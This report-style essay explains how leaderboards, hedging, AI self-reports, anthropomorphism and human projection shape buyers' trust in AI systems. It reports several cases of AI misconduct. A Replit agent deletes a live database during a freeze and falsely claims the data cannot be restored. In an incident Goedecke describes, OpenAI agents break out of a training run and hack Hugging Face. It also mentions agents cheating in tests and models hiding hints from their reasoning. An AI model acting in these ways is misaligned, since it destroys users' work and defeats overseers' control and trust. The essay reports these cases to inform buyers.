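Many buyers consult a public ranking before they choose a model. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then gives each system a score, so that the gap between two scores determines the odds that one beats the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the ranking, describes an adjustment called style control, which adds terms for style:

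log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ × (style difference)

For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their total, then rescaled. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but tiny between answers of 500 and 520. The votes determine γ, the weight of each feature. Length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times that of bulleted or numbered lists (0.031), while headings and bold type had even lower weights. When LMSYS left length out, formatting looked more important (lists had a weight of 0.111) because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

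The adjustment left the top model in place but moved others a long way. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS warned that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Style control may therefore penalise some useful detail. It also can't correct for errors that voters fail to notice.

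A cheerful tone also wins votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone and emoji, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell. Arena had already complained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version, the one firms could use, to the ranking.

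Rankings have improved since. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a correction in May 2026 for a tendency in some newer votes to favour the answer on the left. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking by factual accuracy in July and, in October, an index of how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively present work as complete. For a buyer who wants a model for factual work, these are a better starting point than the overall vote.

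### Expressed doubt

Assertive wording raises confidence in an answer, and expressions of doubt lower it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm completely sure it's". Between these extremes, similar phrases had different effects, with 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure" and 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure".

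Expressions of doubt help people judge an AI system's answers when they accompany the answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues used versions of each explanation that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a system that expresses doubt when it should, they kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.69. The researchers chose the probability cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the improvement somewhat, though other cut-offs also helped. Participants' own answers did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

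Expressions of doubt may help people more when they can look things up. In an experiment on hard medical questions, 404 people could use any resources they liked, and most also had answers from a system that was wrong half the time. When a random half of its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), agreement with the system fell from 81 to 75 per cent, and the share of correct final answers rose from 64 to 73 per cent. Impersonal doubts ("It's unclear, but...") had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the system got 74 per cent right, so the first-person doubts did little more than offset the harm from using it. With a system that is nearly always right, random doubts would more often lead people away from a correct answer.

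AI systems do not yet reliably hedge the right statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first tested hedges placed on exactly the statements known to be wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while their acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly. The paper then used a measure of the system's own uncertainty to place the hedges, and 69 per cent of them fell on errors. Acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent for the hedged errors and from 87 to 49 per cent for the correct statements hedged by mistake, but these differences were not statistically significant.

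Asking a model to state its confidence may not help much either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 work by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, whether the explanation was good or bad. Newer models may do better, but a buyer can find out only by comparing their stated confidence with their results.

### A system's account of itself

When a user asks a model what it can do or why it made a mistake, the model produces the reply as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation. The reply can draw on what the training text contained about AI systems, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It may therefore be well informed about some things, such as an error message earlier in the conversation, but plausible guesswork about others.

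If a buyer asks a system whether it can handle warranty claims, the answer will probably be a fluent yes, which the supplier may have written into the system's instructions. The answer may also be a mistaken no, because the training text describes many older and weaker models. Testing the system on old claims would settle the question better than either answer.

Models have some information about their own workings. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues extracted distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, although the models' ordinary explanations did not convey this to readers. Information about the reasons for their answers seems patchier. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written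 reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested self-reports more directly. Lindsey altered the internal numbers of Claude models to represent a chosen concept, then asked the models whether they detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. That is more often than luck would explain, but far too rarely for a manager to rely on such a report after an accident. Later models may be better at this, but a manager can't tell that from how sincere their explanations sound.

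Even experienced professionals have treated a chatbot's replies as testimony. In January 2026 the press was covering the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how Reuters asked xAI for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Its journalists also saw a post from Grok's account that expressed deep regret for "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters reported this as a statement, and Newsweek, CNBC and The Guardian ran similar stories, some about fixes xAI was supposedly making.

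xAI had announced nothing of the kind. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the post was the result. Grok had no means of investigating the failure and no authority to promise a review, and a request for a defiant refusal to apologise might have worked just as well. Ball suggests that the journalists saw what they were expecting, an official-looking statement from an official-looking account. Reuters later amended its story.

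Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage did something that looks similar in a class action against Google. Their complaint quotes Google's Gemini as confirming that details of N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* came "directly from my internal training data". People usually know whether they have read a book, but Ball explains that a model has no access to its training text once training is over, so Gemini can't report on its own training data any more reliably than on ChatGPT's.

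The lawyers replied that they did not depend on the confession. Jay Edelson, whose firm is acting in the case, pointed to what he called "word-for-word reproduction of passages", which is much better evidence because anyone can compare the output with the book. He added that if Google wanted to argue that Gemini's remarks about its training had no legal significance, "we look forward to that argument". Ball suspects that the quotation was partly tactical, since Google might have to disclose how its model works to rebut it.

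In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. By his account on X, the agent deleted a live database after he had ordered a freeze on changes. When he questioned it about its motives, its replies included the explanation that it had "panicked". Its replies also included a claim that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked.

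Lemkin could test the claim about the data, which was false, but not the claim about panic, which a frightened junior employee might also write after such an accident. A log of the agent's commands and permissions would have been more useful than either claim, because it would have shown that only an instruction in the conversation protected the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would separate live databases from development ones.

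## How human-like presentation leads people to see a mind

Managers readily accept that an AI system deleted a database because it "panicked", since they explain their colleagues' mistakes in the same way. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) theorize that whether people explain non-human things in human terms depends on three factors: how readily knowledge about people comes to mind, the wish to understand and predict, and the need for company.

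### The three-factor theory

When something unfamiliar acts, people tend to draw first on what they know about themselves and other people, especially if the thing resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) describes studies in which researchers prompted this response by giving robots a human shape, a voice, gestures or apparent membership of the participant's own group. Executives spend much of their working lives judging people by their memos and presentations, so they already have a practised way of judging the author when an assistant produces a briefing note in the style of a good chief of staff. A software engineer can also think about the same note in terms of tokens and probabilities, which few executives are used to doing.

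The second cause is what psychologists call effectance motivation, the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by understanding, predicting and controlling them. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces the term to a 1959 paper by White. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz and colleagues, 2010) names uncertainty about causes as one of this motivation's basic triggers. For example, drivers may plead with a car that won't start but rarely wonder about the intentions of one that starts every morning. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes research in which thinking about objects activated the brain areas that people use to infer one another's mental states. Epley took this to mean that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor", although shared brain activity doesn't prove that anyone sincerely believes a gadget has thoughts.

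A finance director whose AI assistant forecasts 4 per cent growth on Monday and 2 per cent on Tuesday will be eager to know why. The director can easily conclude that the assistant is "being more cautious today", but the real cause may be randomness in how it generates text or a changed spreadsheet. People are more inclined to treat a system as if it had a mind when they are anxious about uncertainty and when predicting correctly is important, so this tendency may be strongest in decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

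The third cause is the need for company. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers made people more aware of their loneliness, and those people then saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like. A chief executive planning redundancies can discuss them with very few colleagues, and an assistant that answers at any hour could easily become a confidant. This is a prediction from the theory, since the evidence comes from research on robots and virtual companions, not on business leaders.

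People don't have to like something to see a mind in it, however. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) points out that people think about minds both to get closer to friends and to anticipate what enemies will do. A manager who distrusts an AI system may therefore think it is scheming, while an enthusiast thinks of it as a wise adviser.

### Social responses to computers

People also treat computers socially without believing that anybody is there. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned favours. Participants also thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. Nass and other colleagues describe a study in which people who rated a computer's performance on that computer were kinder than people who gave their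 ratings on a different one. A supplier whose chatbot ends each session by asking "How did I do?" may collect flattering scores for the same reason.

Nass and Moon thought that the participants were following social habits without thinking. They rejected anthropomorphism, meaning a sincere belief that the computer is like a person, as an explanation. Later research on AI systems has found something similar. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review in which users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none, above all when the systems produced language and responded to what the user did. An executive who says "I know it's only software" may be sincere and still react to it as they would to a colleague, and typing "thank you" to a chatbot does not show bad judgement.

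People do not treat computers exactly as they treat each other, though. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room showed many more behaviours that establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Akbulut and colleagues also cite later work in which people adjusted how sociably they behaved according to each technology's human-like cues. The cues a supplier chooses may therefore affect how people treat its system.

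### Over-ready detection of agents

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that evolution made people too quick to detect agents, meaning things that act on purpose. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass can make two mistakes, and fleeing from the wind costs far less than ignoring a lion. Suppose that needless flight costs 1 unit and ignoring a real lion costs 99. If p is the probability of a lion, fleeing is the better choice when

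p × 99 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true whenever p is above 1 per cent. A creature that follows this rule will be wrong most of the times it runs and will still do well. The costs are quite different in purchasing, where wrongly crediting a system with good judgement can be the expensive mistake.

The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment on how people detect other beings. Andersen and colleagues told participants that the chance of meeting another being in a virtual forest was either 5 or 95 per cent, then sent them in to look. The forest was always empty. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but their expectations had a larger effect than the mist. A board that has just heard a supplier describe a "thinking" system is in a similar position to the participants who were told the chance was 95 per cent.

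Conversation is a particularly strong cue that something has a mind. In another experiment that Reinecke and colleagues cite, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back. When the box turned to one side, the infants looked that way too, as they would with a person. Infants rely on conversation more than on whether a thing looks like a person or moves by itself. This may help explain why a plain text window is enough for adults to see a mind.

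In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) suggests that people see a mind in fluent AI systems because language used to be a good sign of one. Until recently, nearly all open-ended, meaningful language came from people. Capraro adds that people could also come to think of human thought as text generation. If that happened in a company, managers who judge staff by their reports and code might see replacing them with AI as obviously justified. Capraro presents this as a hypothesis, without direct evidence yet.

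### The cues and where they come from

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish human-like features that developers add on purpose from those that models learn from human writing. Some features have both origins.

| Cue | Example | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| First person | "I'm available to help you anytime" | Human text, reinforced when developers train the model as an assistant |
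| Name | Alexa | Design choice |
| Voice | Spoken replies with natural intonation | Design choice |
| Typing effect | A "typing" icon before the answer | Design choice |
| Memory | A reference to something the user said last week | Design choice, since the product has to store the information and supply it to the model |
| Expressed emotion | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" | Human text, sometimes reinforced by training for helpfulness |

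A firm can often switch off a voice or a typing icon, but phrases learned from human writing are harder to remove. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogues often used for training. A fifth of the dialogues contained remarks that would be anthropomorphic if a machine made them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like features of ChatGPT's replies into 17 types. They read 2,000 replies from a public collection of conversations and wrote 100 prompts to elicit such behaviour. Many examples are everyday phrases like "I apologize for the confusion" and "Glad you enjoyed it!" Direct questions about feelings often produced disclaimers, but even a disclaimer can contain a human-like cue, as in "As an AI language model, I can understand that". The researchers applied the human-like label generously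 and chose half of the 2,000 replies for containing words such as "I" and "you", so the study can't show how common the behaviour is. The models were also much older than those of late 2026.

Experiments that vary one cue at a time show more clearly which cues matter. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) analysed how 1,485 American adults responded to a simulated language model. Each participant saw 20 answers about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication, and half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

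The voice raised the system's overall human-likeness score by about half a point out of 25, and listeners rated the same answers as slightly more accurate. In Schroeder and Epley's experiments, hearing students' job pitches instead of reading them had a similar effect on employers. The choice between "I" and "the system" made no detectable difference to the human-likeness score. But this was a weak test of the first person because it changed only one pronoun in a stock opening. A long conversation full of "I think" and "I'm worried that" might have more effect. Everyone saw three dots before each answer, so the experiment could not measure the effect of a typing display.

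Other studies have changed several cues at once. Cohn and colleagues describe one in which customers found a chatbot more human-like and trustworthy when it used "I" and "me" and paused before replying. In another, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. Neither study can show which cue caused the effect, though this may not matter to a supplier who uses the cues together.

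### What people attribute to language models

The division of mental capacities into agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling) comes from studies in which people rated many capacities and psychologists looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found the same division in how 410 American adults rated ChatGPT in the summer of 2024. On a scale from 1 to 100, capacities such as planning, reasoning and memory averaged 59, and capacities such as fear, pleasure and guilt averaged 12. (They call the first group "intelligence", but it corresponds closely to agency.)

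Colombatto and Fleming ran the best-known survey in July 2023 and published it in 2024. About two thirds of their American sample gave ChatGPT at least some possibility of consciousness, but that includes anyone who chose more than the minimum of 1 on a scale to 100, even those who thought it barely possible. When Colombatto and colleagues asked their 2024 sample the same question, 57 per cent chose more than 1, and half of all answers were 6 or lower. The average fell from 25.6 to 21.5, though they suspect that differences between the samples explain the fall.

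Later data also show no steady rise in the mental capacities people attribute to language models. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, asked about ten capacities in November 2024 and again, with new participants, in August 2025. On a seven-point scale, ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning and knowing things fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of emotional and related capacities such as self-awareness stayed near 2.2. The models improved between the two surveys, so the ratings did not rise with their ability. The cognitive ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with the systems' mistakes, but the two samples also answered different screening questions about AI.

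In Cohn and colleagues' data, adults aged 18 to 26 were the most sceptical group, rating the system as less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than average. This is evidence against assuming that older executives are immune to the effects of a chatbot's human-like presentation, although none of these surveys sampled executives.

### Presenting a model as a companion, a tool or a machine

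Chen and colleagues also tested whether a short message could change what people attribute to language models. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same introduction, conclusion, graphics and narrator. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

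The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on the seven-point scale, against 2.40 in the other three groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and those of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, but hardly anyone in any group thought the models had bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were inferring more than it told them.

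These changes are modest, and the experiment measured them immediately after a single video. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants and found a similar effect. Executives hear such messages many times from suppliers, newspapers and colleagues, and firms can add to them by giving a system a job title. Nobody knows whether the effects accumulate or fade with repetition.

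People who had watched the tool video trusted the models' output more, on average, than those who had watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). A supplier who wants a buyer's confidence might therefore do better to present its system as a reliable tool than as a warm companion.

### Whether seeing a mind increases reliance

Many earlier studies link anthropomorphism to trust, including studies of shopping chatbots and robots that do arithmetic. One experiment that Colombatto and colleagues cite found that people were slower to lose trust in human-like systems after seeing them make mistakes. Much of this research relies on what people say about their trust, and findings on whether they actually rely on the systems are more mixed.

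Colombatto and colleagues asked participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a choice that they believed was ChatGPT's but that came from an earlier participant. They could then change their own answer, and did so 58 per cent of the time when the two disagreed. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it switched somewhat less. Those who thought it more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more often.

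These are correlations, and people who already like taking ChatGPT's advice may rate its intelligence higher. The advice was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers, so following it hardly helped them. Participants who happened to get more accurate advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent, even when they gave their ratings after receiving the advice.

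In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch different videos, so they could test for cause and effect. Participants then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of its explanations contradicted themselves, and these were split evenly between right and wrong answers. People who had watched the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with between 74 and 76 per cent in the other groups, and the difference was not significant. Attributing more of a mind to the models did not make people rely on Theta noticeably more.

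Viewers of the machine video did agree with fewer of the self-contradictory responses, 57 per cent compared with 62 per cent across all groups, and the statistical test supported a difference. But spotting a contradiction is easier than spotting a false statement. Across all groups, people agreed with Theta 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 71 per cent when it was right. This difference was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have started with mistaken beliefs about the answers.

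On this evidence, reliance on an AI system is more closely associated with belief in its intelligence than with belief in its feelings, so a manager who calls the assistant "she" won't necessarily follow its bad advice. A plain grey text box can also encourage belief in a system's intelligence. Feelings could matter more in other decisions. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which users who had grown fond of a voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one, and staff may be similarly reluctant when their company wants to change supplier.

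### The case for anthropomorphism

The three videos were based on three ways of explaining behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished. The physical stance explains what a thing does by its mechanism, and the design stance by what it is for. The intentional stance treats the thing as an agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and goals. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can often anticipate a move by assuming that it is trying to protect its king, whereas working through the program's calculations by hand would be impractical. The player can do this without believing that Stockfish wants anything.

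In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that describing agents in human terms is by far the best way to predict what they do. His main example is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a training run and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves for the group, and some did work that benefited only the group. The agents formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke writes that thinking of the agents as broadly human-like explains all of these behaviours, which would each need a new explanation from someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs.

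He also points out that writers who took the human-like view had described coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009, when critics could still dismiss the idea. A description written in advance supports their view better than an explanation made up afterwards. He rejects the complaint that describing AI in human terms excuses the developer, since a company would also be to blame if its interns hacked.

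The argument is strong against anyone who expects an agent to behave like a spreadsheet. A manager who gives an agent a goal and access to the company's systems should expect it to look for ways around obstacles, and so should limit its permissions. The manager could also use the intentional stance to make a fair prediction about the agent that had to free shared storage in Gray Swan's tests, because deleting a large file is an efficient way to do that.

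A system can have a goal without being human-like. Stockfish pursues checkmate without nerves or fatigue, so predicting its moves well is little evidence that human psychology applies to it. The theory that AI agents resemble people also doesn't help a manager predict whether they will cooperate, since people sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse. It fits all the models in Gray Swan's tests equally well, even though they differed enormously in how often they cheated.

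Comparing an AI system to a person leads to some predictions that are plainly wrong. It would lead a manager to treat Grok's apology as a sign that the system will be more careful in future. It would also lead the manager to expect more mistakes at the end of a long day, as is likely with a clerk, even though software doesn't get tired.

Thinking of two copies of a model as two colleagues can also lead a manager to expect far more protection from mistakes than they provide. Suppose two clerks each misread a certain kind of policy clause one time in twenty, and their mistakes are independent. Both will misread the same clause only one time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). Two copies of one model with the same error rate may misread nearly the same clauses, in which case the second copy will catch very few of the first one's mistakes.

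### Moral status

Whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake, is a separate question on which informed people disagree. Much of the disagreement is about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness and, as Goedecke reports, has called AI sentience "vanishingly unlikely". Goedecke thinks that Seth's arguments justify doubt but not such confidence, and that nobody knows whether conscious artificial minds are possible. The answer could matter a great deal for how people ought to treat these systems. But an insurer could not use it to work out how often a system misapplies an exclusion, since a conscious system could make that mistake far more often than an unconscious one.

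## How one good answer becomes a belief in general ability

Whatever buyers think about an AI system's mind, they have to decide which jobs to give it, usually after trying only a few. They therefore have to guess from the answers they have seen how well it will do on other tasks. People judge each other the same way. An employer who hears a candidate explain reinsurance well can safely assume that the candidate can add up a column of premiums. That kind of assumption is less safe with an AI system, because its strengths and weaknesses may be nothing like a person's.

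### Scoring a model on the work people give it

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, distinguish two ways of scoring a language model. The usual one takes a fixed set of questions, such as a public benchmark:

performance on a fixed set = Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight p(x) is the question's share of the set, so the sum is simply the proportion of right answers. In a firm, however, people choose which questions the model gets:

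performance in use = Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

The weight h(x|f) is question x's share of the work that people give to model f. It depends on the model because people tend to give a model the work they believe it can do. A business owner might decide after a few trials that a model is good at summarising meetings and bad at answering clients' emails, and use it only for the summaries. A more capable model gets more questions right, which raises its score in use, but people may also give it more questions that it can't answer.

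Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do calculus with several variables, but it fails at calculus with one variable, which students learn first. Suppose a firm has 100 questions of each kind. On a fixed test of all 300, A scores 33 per cent and B scores 67 per cent. In use, the firm's owner soon sees that A can only do arithmetic and gives it nothing else, so A scores 100 per cent. After watching B solve a problem with several variables, the owner assumes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. B again scores 67 per cent, and all 100 of its wrong answers are in single-variable calculus, which nobody thinks to check.

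Whether the firm is worse off with B depends on how well its staff do calculus, because with A they must answer those 200 questions themselves. If they get 90 per cent right, the firm has 280 correct answers with A and 200 with B. If they get 40 per cent right, it has 180 with A, and B is the better choice despite the owner's mistake.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that even when one model gets right everything a weaker model does, some way of assigning work makes the weaker model score higher in use, unless one of the two is perfect or always wrong. The proof shows only that this reversal is possible. How often it happens depends on what people infer from the answers they see.

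### What people infer from a single answer

The human generalization function describes how seeing a system's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether it will answer another correctly. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues asked online workers how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the workers how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. With most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change it.

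The changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model the researchers trained on these examples, could partly predict. It identified which pairs would change someone's belief with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that people who see a model fail a chemistry question will probably revise their view of its knowledge of metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom will hardly affect what they expect of its arithmetic. Across random pairs, the predicted chance that someone would change their mind was higher after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

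These inferences are sensible for a human colleague but sometimes wrong for a model. When Meta's Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question about income and saving, people became more confident that it could do a short sum with brackets and minus signs, but it got the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked players' positions in a football match after some of them swapped, then failed at an almost identical puzzle.

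Vafa and colleagues next estimated how well people's beliefs would fit eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. A model scored higher when people were confident in its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 came top with 0.569, and Alpaca scored 0.466. The researchers then considered a cautious user who hands over a question only when at least 99 per cent sure that the model will answer it correctly, and they made wrong answers count 99 times as much. GPT-4 now came last with 0.379, and Alpaca scored 0.392. They conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the work people choose for them.

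The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The gap is only 0.013, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. The researchers also divide each model's score by the highest score it could have reached. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the resulting score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the wrong answers on average, and giving fewer wrong answers barely improves it. A cautious firm could still have been much better off with GPT-4. The result does suggest that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's remaining mistakes than those of much weaker models.

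### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make such mistakes because they judge an AI system with a mental model that works well for humans. In this "ability model", everyone has a single level of ability in a field and every task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success at an easy one, and failure at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure at a hard one.

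Suppose a strong claims clerk decides 99 per cent of simple claims and 60 per cent of difficult ones correctly, while a weak clerk manages 90 and 10 per cent. The strong clerk is six times as likely as the weak one to get a difficult claim right, but only 1.1 times as likely to get a simple claim right. The weak clerk is ten times as likely as the strong one to get a simple claim wrong, but only 2.25 times as likely to get a difficult claim wrong. A manager judging clerks is therefore right to be impressed by success on difficult claims and alarmed by failure on simple ones.

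The trouble starts when the manager ranks the AI system's tasks by how hard they are for clerks. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and express it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the manager correctly sees what is hard for the system, and if it is 1, the manager relies entirely on what is hard for people.

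Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict how well ChatGPT would do. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the questions people found easy and about the same share of those they found hard.

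The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results expected a very different pattern. They put its chance of success at around 90 per cent on the easiest questions and 65 per cent on the hardest, which was too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones. Another 222 people predicted the results of a random person, and their estimates fell from about 85 per cent on the easiest questions to 30 per cent on the hardest. The smaller drop for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, but it may also reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics. The most optimistic tenth of those predicting human results expected a drop about as small as the one predicted for ChatGPT.

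Participants also learned how ChatGPT had done on one more question. A success raised their expectations more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy, as the ability model predicts. But ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how hard the questions were for people, so participants had no reason to take that difficulty into account.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Most users know very little about how a system works or what its developers trained it on, and how hard a task is for humans is at least a place to start. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the error but might need far more trials. Projection does less harm the more closely a system's performance tracks human difficulty, and on these questions ChatGPT 3.5's performance did not track it at all.

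### Why a firm adopts for everything or nothing

Projection can distort a firm's decisions even after it has seen plenty of evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a firm with two kinds of work, one easy for people and one hard. The firm knows how good its staff are, believes in the ability model and projects fully (λ = 1). If the AI is better than the staff at the hard work and worse at the easy work, the most profitable choice is selective adoption, with the AI doing only the hard work.

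The firm tries this and sees the AI outperform its staff. In the firm's mental model, this can only mean that the AI has more ability than they do. It concludes that the AI must also be better at the easy work, and hands that over too. If the AI had done worse than the staff, the firm would have concluded that it had less ability and stopped using it altogether. A firm that reasons this way therefore never settles on selective adoption, even when that would make the most money.

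Using no AI is always a stable choice, because a firm that gives the system no work sees no results that might change its low opinion. Full adoption is stable if the system does well enough across both kinds of work for the firm to keep rating it above the staff. The firm will notice some failures at the easy work, but because it assumes a single level of ability explains all the results, it can attribute those failures to bad luck. Such a stable choice is called a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The firm's decision is the best one given its belief, and its belief fits the evidence produced by that decision as well as its mistaken mental model allows. Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that improves over time, which the firm adopts later than it should and then uses too widely.

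Many firms use AI for some jobs and not for others, which a firm with full projection would never do for long. A manager who compares error rates job by job does not need a theory about the system's general ability. The theorem describes an extreme case, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment to see how close people come to it.

Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people, who got 78 per cent right, and half were hard, with 23 per cent right. The AI got 66 per cent right on both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten further problems of each kind. The expected results of the four possible choices are easy to work out:

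| Choice | Successes on 10 easy problems | Successes on 10 hard problems | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everything (full adoption) | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| AI for hard problems only (selective adoption) | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| No AI | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the researchers called it a black box and avoided any reference to a human being. Among those who met Morgan, 34 per cent chose full adoption, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the black box. Fewer of the Morgan group made the best choice, selective adoption (55 per cent, compared with 73 per cent).

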